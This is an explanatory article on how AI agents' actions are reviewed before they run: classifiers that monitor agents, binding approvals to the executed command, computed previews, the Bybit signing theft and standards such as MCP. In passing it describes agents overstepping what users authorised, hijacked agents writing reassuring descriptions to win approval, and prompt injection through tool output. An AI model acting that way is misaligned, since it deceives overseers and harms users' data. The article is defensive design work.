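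Anthropic says it removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that claims in it, such as that the user has already approved something, can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes tool output because that can contain hostile instructions from outside, such as text on a web page, which could mislead the classifier.

The company also tested other combinations of inputs on overeager actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the requests.

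This is useful evidence against giving a reviewer more text by default, but it is limited. Anthropic's article doesn't report how large the drop was, and the test set had only 52 actions. The test added messages and tool results together, so it can't show how much harm the agent's prose did by itself. Neither this test nor the experiment with 1,053 testers examined whether people would do better without descriptions.

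The removal has a drawback, which Anthropic illustrates with an agent that proposes to act on "job abc123". If the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the identifier in the output of a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against hostile instructions. To compensate, the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The classifier is meant to block that, since the job might belong to someone else. The rule is safe, but it will also block some agents that looked up the right job.

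Anthropic later gave the classifier some computed facts. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last committed version, which is harmless if nothing has changed since then but can destroy a day's work if the user hasn't committed it. The command alone doesn't show whether there is work to lose, so Anthropic now shows the classifier the output of `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, before such a command runs. The harness also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code or opens a pull request.

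Anthropic made these additions as part of its response to tests by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, including the repository's state and visibility. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic changed several things at once, including its rules for handling data, so the computed facts may account for only part of the improvement.

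Facts about a code repository don't help with a database. For the DELETE command, the harness could run the trial itself and attach the counts for each table, as it does with the output of `git status`.

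## How can an approval be tied to the action that then runs?

Suppose the reviewer in the invented example refuses the DELETE command, and the agent proposes a narrower one:

`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%@test.example'`

The trial run now shows 40 accounts and 23 orders, all created by the developers, and the reviewer approves. This approval protects the company only if the screen showed the real command and the harness then runs only that command. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, an application built on Claude Code's harness can edit a call after the user approves it.

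### What you see is what you sign

Researchers working on digital signatures studied the first problem in the 1990s. A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. But the software that displays the file may show the signer something different from what the file contains.

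In 1998 the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the requirement "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. According to their company, Cryptomathic, it means being able to demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and letting them sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

Taken literally, the phrase is wrong, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out. A signer never sees the bits of a file, only one of many possible ways to display them. They therefore restate the requirement as a comparison between two displays:

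`F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)`

Here *doc* is the signed file. F_S is the series of steps that turns it into an image on the signer's screen, and F_V does the same for whoever verifies the signature later. The symbol ≡ means that the two images have the same meaning, even if they look different. For instance, a faxed order remains valid even if the copy is blurred, as long as the recipient can tell that it is complete and unambiguous. In a 2008 paper on robust WYSIWYS, Jøsang and AlFayyadh likewise wanted a document's visible form to stay consistent from one computer to another.

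This is hard with file formats such as XML, where a document's appearance depends on a separate stylesheet. A different stylesheet could hide a clause of a contract without changing the signed data. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy display for XML documents that works with signed stylesheets.

When a person approves an agent's action, the command must mean the same thing on the reviewer's screen as it does to the program that runs it. The altered shell commands described earlier did not meet this requirement.

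Engineers often solve the display problem with a trusted display, a screen that the suspect software can't write to. A hardware wallet, for example, is a small device with its own screen and buttons that stores the owner's signing key. The computer sends it a transaction, the device decodes the transaction and displays the result, and the owner presses a button on the device to sign. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes this as a direct path from the secure chip to the screen, bypassing the software that someone could tamper with.

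A phone isn't automatically a trusted display. Many services let users confirm an action with a passkey, a signing key stored on the phone. But Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the phone signs data from the service without displaying it, so the user sees only what the web page shows. In their experiments, using a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. However, the approvers were simulations and language models, and a separate device should matter most when somebody has taken over the computer.

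### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Its employees thought they were approving a routine transfer from an offline wallet to one connected to the Internet. Several of them had to sign, but they all used the same web interface, which the thieves had altered. The interface displayed a legitimate transaction, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the employees signed a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the offline wallet with one that gave the thieves control.

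The signatures were valid, and the blockchain carried out what the employees had signed. The only failure was that the screen didn't match the signed transaction, and the money was lost as a result. Requiring several signatures didn't help much, because the signers all relied on the same display.

The signers had hardware wallets too. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that helped trace the money, told Communications of the ACM that the signers didn't check the full details on the device before signing. Trail of Bits places more of the blame on the device, which didn't fully show what the transaction would do. Both are probably right, since people have little reason to study a screen they can't interpret.

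Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests that a simulation would have let the employees see where the money was going before they signed. It might have, but only if its result had appeared somewhere other than on the altered page.

### A digest of the approved call

Once the screen shows the right call, the harness has to make sure that the same call runs. A common way to do this uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a digest. With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The binding works like this:

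1. The harness stores the proposed call and computes its digest.
2. It shows the reviewer the stored call.
3. If the reviewer approves, it records the approval together with the digest.
4. Just before execution, it computes the digest of the call it is about to run, and refuses to run it if the two digests differ.

The harness first has to put the call in a standard form. The same call can list the tool before the inputs or the inputs before the tool, and the two versions would have different digests although they mean the same thing. Kodathala and colleagues write the calculation as:

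`Δ = Canon(q)`, `h = H(JCS(Δ))`

The tool call *q* includes the tool, its inputs and some context, such as the session and the user. Canon turns *q* into a structured description, Δ. JCS is a published standard for writing such data in one fixed way, with the fields always in the same order. H is the hash function SHA-256. The agent's own explanation is never part of Δ, so rewording that explanation doesn't affect the approval.

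In their design, a gateway on a separate computer does this. A passkey on the user's phone signs data that includes the digest, and the gateway then runs only the call it stored. Each approval also has an expiry time and a number that the gateway accepts only once. Without these, an agent with permission to pay a bill today could reuse that approval to pay it again tomorrow.

Harnesses often don't tie an approval to the action that then runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten harnesses and could measure this binding in eight. In four of those eight, something such as the component that resumes a paused agent could still change the action after it was approved.

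Even a correct digest covers only what went into it. The command `python3 setup.py` has the same digest after someone rewrites `setup.py`, and a DELETE command has the same digest whether it goes to a test copy or to the production database. So the harness has to include the script's contents and the database's address in the data it digests. It also has to make the last check as close as possible to the program that receives the command. If it compares the digests and then passes the command through a shell, it can't detect any changes the shell makes.

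Binding also treats each action separately. Hossain and colleagues point out that a permitted action can complete a workflow the user has forbidden, and approving actions one at a time can't reveal this. In their auditor example, the digests of the email and the attached `report.csv` would match the approved ones even though the file contains the raw invoice rows. To catch this, the harness has to track where the data came from, as their design does.

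### Saved plans and a recheck before commit

The narrower DELETE command has the same digest no matter how many rows it matches when it runs. To tie the approval to the command's effects, the harness also has to check the state of the system.

Terraform's saved plans partly tie an approval to the action that runs. The command `terraform plan -out=approved.tfplan` saves the plan to a file, and `terraform apply approved.tfplan` carries out that plan without making a new one or asking for confirmation. The file contains a copy of the configuration, so later edits don't affect the plan.

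Terraform also ties the plan to one version of its state record, which has a serial number that Terraform raises when it saves a changed state. If the number was 41 when Terraform made the plan and a colleague's change has since raised it to 42, Terraform rejects the plan as stale, and someone has to make and approve a new one.

An agent can lose this protection by leaving out the file name. Without it, `terraform apply` makes a new plan, and with `-auto-approve` it carries out that plan immediately. A user who approved the output of an earlier `terraform plan` would have approved a list of changes that Terraform never used.

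The stale-plan check can be too strict or too loose. It rejects a plan even if the colleague changed only an unrelated server. But if somebody changes a server on the cloud company's website, Terraform's recorded state stays the same, so Terraform still accepts the plan. Terraform has a separate safeguard for values that were unknown at planning time. Once such a value is known, Terraform gets a final plan from the provider for the resource that uses it, and stops if this contradicts the approved plan. By then, it may already have changed other resources.

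With a database, the harness can execute the approved command by repeating the trial run and committing the transaction if the result matches the preview. For the narrower command, it would delete the rows, count the deletions in each table, and commit only if it found 40 accounts and 23 orders. Otherwise it would roll back and show the reviewer the new numbers. Because the harness counts rows it has already deleted within the transaction, an account that someone adds after the count will not be deleted.

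The accounts to be deleted can change even if their number doesn't. If one developer deletes a test account and another creates one, the total is still 40. The harness can detect this by storing a digest of the deleted rows' account numbers during the preview and comparing it with the digest from the real run. The earlier command that deletes 100 random accounts would almost always fail this comparison.

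Requiring an exact match will sometimes stop a harmless action, as the version check did in the test by Zheng and colleagues. A harness could instead ask the reviewer to approve conditions, for example that the command deletes at most 45 accounts and none with a paid order. The approval would still be valid after small changes, but it would also permit some deletions that the reviewer never saw.

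The tightest way to tie an approval to the action would be to leave the trial's transaction open while the reviewer reads, and commit it on approval. The previewed deletion would then be the real one. But PostgreSQL would keep the rows locked until the reviewer decided. With the original command, 272 customers would be unable to place an order during that time.

None of this works for an action that the harness can't roll back, such as sending an email. In that case, the harness can only recheck the recipient and the attachment just before sending.

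### Amount and payee

EU payment law has required both an accurate display and binding for years. When someone pays online, the bank often asks for extra proof of identity, such as a code from the bank's app. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four requirements, together called dynamic linking:

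- The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The article also requires payment companies to protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. Otherwise, a code could be correctly bound to a payment the payer never saw, just as the signatures at Bybit were bound to a transaction the signers never saw.

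The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. One design that would fit is:

`code = MAC(k, amount, payee, n)`

A MAC (message authentication code) is a kind of digest that only someone with the secret key *k* can compute, and *n* is a number used once. If a customer approves €84 for a theater and the request reaches the bank as €840, the bank computes a different code and rejects the payment.

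Batch payments are harder. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code has to cover every account number in a file that might contain thousands. In *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, the European Banking Authority answered that it does, and that changing, adding or removing any account number has to invalidate the code. But the only amount the article mentions is the batch total. Read literally, it would let €500 move from one payee to another in the batch, since neither the total nor the list of payees would change.

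The EU is replacing these payment rules, and its Council adopted a position on the new ones on October 29, 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

Kodathala and colleagues model agent approvals on dynamic linking, but they want an approval to cover the complete action. Payments are unusually easy because the two facts that matter most are always the amount and the payee. An email has recipients, text and attachments, and a shell command can do almost anything, so no short list of fields would be safe for every tool.

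Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, binds a user's approval to the purchase an agent makes. It records approvals in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorized. In the original design, if the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, and then the user signs the same cart. Any later change to the price invalidates the signatures, so the user, the merchant and the payment company can all check what was in the approved cart.

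A user who won't be present signs an intent mandate beforehand, such as permission to buy two tickets for up to $100 when they go on sale. The agent can then make any purchase within those limits, even if it pays $99 when the same tickets were available for $84. The user has approved a range of actions, so the only preview is a precise description of that range.

Kodathala and colleagues define a rule for such advance permissions. Every input must match what the user approved, except for fields that the signed permission explicitly leaves open within a limit. The permission must also expire and allow only a fixed number of uses. In the ticket example, the price could vary up to $100, but the agent couldn't change the event or buy twice.

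### Consent Integrity

Weng combines these ideas in a property called Consent Integrity. A system has it if every consequential action meets four conditions:

1. Truthful rendering: a trusted program derives what the reviewer sees from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: the display includes the facts that matter for security, even if the command is written in an obscure way. These include network connections, programs downloaded and run, passwords read, irreversible deletions, extra privileges gained, and files written outside the project.
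3. Trusted path: the agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer the prompt.
4. Binding to execution: no other action can run under that approval.

The trusted program's task is harder than a hardware wallet's. A payment needs only a little decoding before a person can understand it. An agent's action may arrive as a request to start another program with a long list of inputs, and the trusted program has to determine what that would do. No program can do this for every action. Weng's standard example is compiled software, which exists only as machine code.

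Weng therefore defines a weaker version that a real system could meet. Its second condition requires only the facts the analyzer can reliably extract. If the analyzer can't classify an action, the screen has to label it uninspectable or high-risk, and the reviewer decides. The other three conditions stay the same. The aim is that no dangerous action runs after a clean-looking prompt or without a prompt.

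Even the full version wouldn't guarantee that the reviewer understands the screen, a question Weng leaves to future studies. The listed facts also don't include the size of an effect, so a display for the original DELETE command would arguably meet the second condition if it warned of an irreversible deletion without showing the 312 accounts or the 1,905 orders.

### One list behind two error rates

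Weng built a prototype of the analyzer in about 500 lines of Python. It decodes the command, looks for dangerous effects, and reads any script the command would run, such as `deploy.py` in `python3 deploy.py`. It also tracks files that came from the Internet so it can warn the reviewer if the agent later runs one.

The main test used GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, which Weng turned into 1,330 commands. To see how often the prototype would interrupt normal work, Weng also ran it on 28,798 commands from tldr-pages, a collection of everyday examples for 6,503 tools. The 8.9 percent in this table follows by subtraction:

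| Prototype's response | Known misuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt that labels the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype showed a prompt for 90.0 percent of the misuses and 95.9 percent of the normal commands, so a prompt by itself was no sign of misuse. A named danger was more informative, since it was over three times as common among the misuses as among the normal commands, where the rate was 8.9 percent. Part of that 8.9 percent is justified, because some normal commands, such as those that delete files, really are risky.

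Both problems come from the analyzer's list of trusted tools. If a tool isn't on the list, the analyzer labels the command uninspectable. This alone accounts for 83.4 percent of the normal commands. If the tool is on the list and the analyzer recognizes no danger, the command runs without a prompt. All 133 misuses that passed silently used a trusted tool.

If a text editor isn't on the list, the user gets a prompt every time the agent opens a file with it. Adding the editor removes those prompts, but many editors can also start other programs, and the analyzer may not recognize a command that uses the editor this way. A longer list therefore means fewer needless prompts but more missed misuses. Weng concludes that an analyzer that only reads commands and scripts can't avoid this trade-off, and suggests observing what programs do as they run. Such observations nearly eliminated needless blocks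 in the experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues.

Neither figure directly measures risk or annoyance at work. Of the 133 silent passes, 85 wrote to temporary folders and eight did something harmless in itself, such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files that would matter only if a later step used them. The remaining 21, or 1.6 percent of all the misuses, were more clearly failures of the analyzer, such as commands that break out of an editor. The 87.0 percent is probably also too high for everyday use, because the collection includes thousands of tools that a typical agent rarely runs.

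However, the 10.0 percent may be too low. It was 15.0 percent before Weng extended the analyzer to recognize more kinds of danger and retested it on the same catalogue, so the analyzer might do worse on new misuses. The prototype also got a perfect score on 22 malicious cases that Weng had put together, but an earlier version had done so on its own test cases and still missed common misuses.

The prototype covers only part of the property. It includes the analyzer, the display text and the digest check, which refused all three substituted actions in a small test. Weng assumed the trusted path and assumed that the agent could act only through the analyzer. The tests used prepared commands and a stand-in program, not a commercial agent. In a real system, the operating system would have to confine the agent and send every shell command, network request and file change through the analyzer. If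 the agent had any other route, an action could run without a prompt, and there would be no approval to check it against.

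## Which previews should count as evidence for approval?

Weng's prototype was 3.4 times as likely to name a danger for a known misuse as for a normal command. This likelihood ratio shows how the warning should change a reviewer's estimate that a command is misuse. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. In this test, the prototype was also 2.4 times as likely to show no prompt for a misuse as for a normal command, so the absence of a prompt was also a reason for suspicion.

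A reviewer deciding whether to approve an action needs a preview that usually looks reassuring when the action is harmless and rarely does when the action is harmful.

### What a reassuring screen is worth

In an example with invented numbers, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and 200 of them (2 percent) are harmful, meaning that a user who knew every effect would refuse them. A reassuring description accompanies 90 percent of the harmful actions and 95 percent of the harmless ones. A computed preview looks clean, meaning that it shows nothing the reviewer would object to, for 10 percent of the harmful actions and 98 percent of the harmless ones.

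| What the reviewer sees | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| A reassuring description | 180 | 9,310 | 1.9% |
| An alarming description | 20 | 490 | 3.9% |
| A clean computed preview | 20 | 9,604 | 0.2% |
| A computed preview that shows a problem | 180 | 196 | 47.9% |

The reassuring description lowers the risk from 2.0 to 1.9 percent, which is too little to affect a decision. The clean computed preview lowers it to about 0.2 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same results in one step:

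`odds after = odds before × P(preview | harmful) / P(preview | harmless)`

A clean preview multiplies the prior odds of 200:9,800 by 0.10/0.98, which gives 20:9,604, or a risk of 0.21 percent. If the reviewer also reads a reassuring description whose errors are unrelated to the preview's, the risk falls only to 0.20 percent.

The remaining risk also depends on the agent and the task. If 20 percent of an agent's proposals were harmful, a clean preview would still leave a risk of 2.5 percent. How much risk is acceptable depends on what the user could lose. At a risk of 0.2 percent, an action that could destroy $1 million of data has an expected loss of about $2,000, so half an hour of extra checking is probably worthwhile. For an edit that anyone can undo in a minute, even a 2 percent risk may be acceptable.

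The experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues allows a rough check on the invented numbers. If every dangerous task that ended in harm counts as an approval, their reviewing model approved 7.8 percent of the dangerous commands and 99.0 percent of the safe ones when it could see observed effects. With a prior risk of 2 percent, a command it approved would have about a 0.16 percent chance of being dangerous. With predicted effects, the risk is nearly as low, 0.21 percent, but only because the model also refused most of the safe commands. A low ratio is not enough, because people will turn off a check that blocks most of their work.

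### Sincere mistakes and missing effects

An agent that is about to do damage may hesitate as rarely as one time in ten, because it normally proposes actions that it believes are harmless. By the time an action reaches the approval screen, the agent has already avoided most of the dangers it could recognize. If it had noticed that its pattern also matched customers, for example, it would probably have written a different pattern.

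Suppose 160 of the 200 harmful actions are sincere mistakes. In those cases the agent believes the action is harmless, so it writes a reassuring sentence as often as it would for a harmless action, which is 95 percent of the time, or 152 cases. In the other 40 cases, something in the context points to the danger, and the agent writes a reassuring sentence in only 28. That makes 180 reassuring sentences in total. The description is useful as evidence only because of the 40 cases where the context points to the danger. If every harmful action were a sincere mistake, the ratio would be exactly 1.

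A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, so the 2 percent risk would fall. But it still wouldn't recognize the mistakes it did make, so its reassurances might be no better as evidence. A reassuring sentence could even indicate a slightly higher risk, 2.1 percent instead of 2, if all the harmful actions came from a hijacked agent that always wrote something reassuring.

A computed preview has the same weakness for any effect it can't show, because it looks the same whether or not the harm is there. The figure of 10 percent assumes the preview reveals the harm in 90 percent of harmful cases. If it revealed the harm in only half of them, a clean preview would leave a risk of 1.0 percent. If it revealed the harm in only 5 percent, the risk would be 1.9 percent, no better than with the description.

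Whether a preview shows the harmful effects matters more than what share of all the effects it shows. A count of the matching accounts misses most of the rows that the original DELETE command removes, but a reviewer who saw 312 would still notice a problem. If the agent instead uses the narrower pattern, it matches exactly 40 test accounts, but support staff might have used one of them to enter 600 telephone orders for real customers. The count would then be 40, as expected, and the reviewer would have no warning from it that the cascade also deletes those orders.

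A preview that counts only accounts would miss such a loss every time, even if it were wrong about only one in ten of the agent's actions overall. An average error rate can therefore hide a type of action for which the preview is useless.

### Six tests for a preview

The first five tests address the reasons a harmful action can reach the reviewer with a clean preview, and the last covers how often these reasons occur.

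1. Origin: could the agent have changed the preview without changing the action?
2. Coverage: does the preview show the effects that could do harm here, and list the kinds it can't show?
3. Freshness: is the system still in the state that the program examined?
4. Binding: can only the previewed action run under this approval?
5. Legibility: can this reviewer tell a harmful result from a harmless one in the time available?
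6. Measured error: how often does the preview look clean for harmful actions, and how often does it show a problem for harmless ones?

Computed output can fail the origin test if it passes through the agent. If the agent does the trial run itself and then writes "Dry run: 40 rows", the reviewer is reading a model-written description of a computed preview, and the agent could have copied the number from the wrong run. A preview script that the agent wrote has a similar problem, because the agent may have made the same mistake in both the script and the command. The harness has to run a program that the agent can't alter and show the output directly to the reviewer.

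Doing well on one test doesn't make up for failing another. Suppose the harm in 30 percent of harmful cases comes from something that changes after the preview. The preview will look clean in nearly all of those cases no matter how good its coverage is, so the remaining risk can't fall much below 0.6 percent.

Making a preview easier to read can remove facts that a reviewer needs. The security company Snyk cautions that labels like "Low" and green checkmarks "imply guarantees that may not exist". A label is a conclusion that the reviewer can't check without the facts behind it, though colored labels may have helped in the wallet experiment. If an analyzer finds no deletion in a command, the screen should show "No deletion found" rather than "Safe", since the analyzer may not recognize every way to delete a file.

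Developers need many harmful test cases, as well as ordinary ones, to measure a preview's error. If a preview catches the harm in all of *n* randomly chosen harmful cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 percent therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss. Weng's perfect score on 22 malicious cases would be compatible with missing one in eight, even if the cases had been a random sample.

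### The tests applied to six actions

All the previews in this table pass the origin test if the harness produces them. The table has no column for measured error because no published study appears to report how often reviewers see nothing wrong in any of these previews when the action is harmful.

| Action | Computed preview | Coverage | Freshness and binding | Legibility | What it is good evidence of |
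|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | A diff from the file's current text | Every changed line, but not what the file does when it runs | Store a digest of the old file and the edit, and recheck both before saving | Good for a few lines, poor for hundreds | Which text will change |
| Database write | A trial run that counts changes in every table | All changed rows, but not emails or other outside effects | Repeat the counts in the real transaction and commit only if they match | Good if the expected number stands beside the count | Which data will change |
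| Infrastructure change | A saved plan | Managed resources, but not the data in them, attached scripts or unknown values | Apply the saved file after checking for outside changes | Fair, if replacements and deletions stand out | Which resources the tool will create, change or destroy |
| Payment | The amount and payee, decoded from the request on a trusted display | Nearly complete for a simple transfer, but not whether the user owes the money | A single-use code tied to the amount and payee | Good | Who will receive how much |
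| Email | Full addresses, text and attachments, with the source of each attachment | The whole message, but not who else will read it | Compare digests just before sending | Good for the text, poor for large attachments | What will leave the company, and for which addresses |
| Click on an outside website | The button's label and nearby text, such as the price, read from the page by the harness | Only what the page shows, not what the website's server will do | Reread the page just before the click, though the server can still change | Good, but the website's owner controls the wording | What the page displayed |

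The payment row shows how a preview can pass every test and still omit information the approver needs. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who gets a false invoice into a company's system. The agent recommends an urgent payment with a convincing explanation, and the finance manager approves it without checking the bank details. Displaying the amount and payee correctly would not have stopped this, because both were what the agent intended. A harness could also show a computed fact, such as "This supplier's last 14 payments went to a different account."

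The email address `all-customers@` is short and correct, but a message sent to it might reach 25,000 people. If the company runs its own mail system, the harness can look up the number of recipients. It can't do this for an outside mailing list, so the screen should show that the number is unknown.

### Actions without a computed preview

If no program can work out an action's effects, the harness can sometimes have the agent choose a reversible action instead. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a blog post on destructive commands, suggests moving files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them, and then inspecting what moved. The reviewer can then check a record of the move before approving the permanent deletion. The post also advises checking the destination for files with the same names, since a move can overwrite them. Similarly, the agent can draft an email instead of sending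 it, or make a reservation that the user can cancel instead of a nonrefundable booking.

An agent can try some actions on a small part of the job. If it has to cancel 300 subscriptions on a supplier's website, it can cancel one and stop. The user then checks the account and the confirmation email before approving the other 299. This is weaker than a trial run, because the first subscription may not be typical and its cancellation is real, but it shows what the website does.

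The harness can also limit the damage in advance. *The blast radius principle* recommends doing work that doesn't need production over a connection that can't reach it, and testing that a backup can be restored. In the PocketOS accident, credentials limited to the staging system would have made the agent's guess about the volume harmless.

If none of this is possible, the screen should state that no computed preview exists. The reviewer should then keep roughly the same estimate of the risk as before they read the agent's description, and decide based on the possible loss. For an expensive purchase on an unfamiliar website, that probably means the user reads the page and clicks the button themselves. A predicted preview can still be useful as a warning, because it may point to something the user can check. A reassuring prediction shouldn't count for much until someone has measured the predictor's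 accuracy on that kind of action.

### What the standards and the law ask for

Three documents deal with what human reviewers should see or understand, and none of them makes a computed preview compulsory.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, usually part of the harness, calls them. The current specification is dated July 28, 2026. Its chapter on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends having a person in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends that clients "Present confirmation prompts to the user for operations" and "Show tool inputs to the user before calling the server". All three recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in technical standards allows exceptions for good reasons, unlike MUST.

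Tool inputs are the raw call. A client that displayed the DELETE command and asked for a yes or no would follow all of this advice, but the reviewer would not see the 312 accounts or the 1,905 orders. The specification's reason for showing inputs is to prevent data leaks. Inputs are more useful for that purpose, because the call often shows a recipient's address or a password.

MCP servers can also attach labels to their tools, such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. Under the specification, clients MUST treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol project explained on its blog in March 2026 that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Even an accurate label describes the tool, not each call, so a deletion tool has the same label whether it is about to delete 40 accounts or 312. According to the post,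 no client displayed the labels in its approval prompts at that time. A working group is considering whether to evaluate some labels at runtime, which could make them more like computed previews.

The software security nonprofit OWASP (2025) lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09) among the risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Microsoft summarizes this risk as "Abusing user trust and authority bias to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information". In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post introducing the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions.

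Security companies have turned this entry into more specific advice. SecureFlag recommends "simple, system-generated risk summaries" and independent checks, and warns against treating a model's explanation as a guarantee of safety. This advice is close to the origin test. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists "Consent laundering via read-only previews", where opening a supposedly harmless preview triggers a real effect. To prevent this, SecureFlag says previews should make no network calls or state changes. Read strictly, that would rule out database trial runs, which change rows and then restore them. A more practical rule would forbid lasting changes and anything the harness can't undo.

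Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. When these rules take effect, providers will have to design such systems so that overseers can "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" and "disregard, override or reverse" it. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output.

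The article specifies what overseers must be able to do and lets the provider decide what the screen shows. A preview that omits the orders without saying so would be hard to reconcile with a duty to make limitations understandable, but a provider might argue that a clear manual is enough. An agent that cleans up a customer database would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway. The EU's payment rules are far more specific and name the two facts the payer has to know.

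### Should descriptions carry any weight?

One position is that reviewers should give an agent's description no weight at all. A sincerely mistaken agent reassures reviewers as often as a correct one, so its description provides almost no evidence, and experiments suggest that fluent text makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Removing the description would also save reading time. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its classifier, which shows that a reviewer can work without it.

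This argument holds for reassuring descriptions, but descriptions have other uses. If an agent writes that a command may affect real customers, the reviewer should take that seriously. In the invented example, the risk is roughly twice as high when the description is alarming. The reviewer can also test a specific claim, such as a number of accounts, against a trial run.

Defenders of descriptions can also argue that a computed preview shows what will change but not why, and that a reviewer can't judge a count of 312 without knowing what the command is for. Many users also can't read SQL or a Terraform plan, so without a description they would approve blindly or refuse everything. On this view, the 10 percent figure for clean previews already depends on the description, because "clean" means that the effects fit the purpose. If reviewers who didn't know the purpose accepted the preview in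 60 percent of the harmful cases, their approvals would carry a risk of 1.2 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

That is a good argument for showing a purpose, but the agent isn't the only possible source. The user's request often states the purpose, and templates or a second model can make technical output readable without using the agent's account. If the agent has to supply the purpose, the screen can label it "The agent's stated aim" and show it separately from the computed effects. The remaining disagreement is about whether readers would keep the two separate in their minds. Someone who reads "40 test accounts" first might see the 312 as a technicality, and no experiment appears to have tested whether the order matters.

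### Should automated checks replace human approval?

Automation is easiest to justify for the checks that people do worst. Users approve nearly everything, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A program compares two numbers as reliably on the five-hundredth prompt as on the first. The chipmaker NVIDIA recommends that companies block writes to certain sensitive files outside the agent's workspace even if the user approves them. The Model Context Protocol project similarly advises client developers to "keep your actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", meaning fixed rules that a program enforces.

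But someone has to write those rules, and no program can account for facts that nobody has recorded, such as support staff's use of a test account for telephone orders. A fixed rule also blocks legitimate work, for instance when a user wants the agent to change a protected settings file. A model can make finer distinctions than a fixed rule, but if it is given only the command, it can miss the same harmful commands that people miss because they look harmless.

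Automated checks can also select which actions a person reviews. Suppose the harness in the invented example prompts the reviewer only when the computed preview shows a problem. The reviewer then gets 376 prompts instead of 10,000, and almost half are for harmful actions, so reading them carefully is worth the effort. The other 20 harmful actions run without a prompt.

If the reviewer instead got all 10,000 prompts and refused 13.6 percent of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did with their dangerous commands, 173 harmful actions would run. With 376 prompts, the reviewer might do as well as the people who used Hossain and colleagues' best screen, who approved 24.2 percent of the unsafe requests. The reviewer would then approve about 44 harmful actions, and about 64 would run in total, including the 20 that never caused a prompt. The size of the gain is uncertain because this comparison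 combines invented numbers with rates from two very different experiments, but it suggests that a reviewer could stop more harm by seeing far fewer prompts.

The preview can't show the harm in the 20 actions that didn't trigger an approval prompt, so a better reviewer wouldn't reduce their number. The harness could still prompt for approval of some of them if the preview listed the kinds of effects it can't show. For example, it could require a person's approval for any action that adds rows to `outgoing_mail`, because those rows later become emails.
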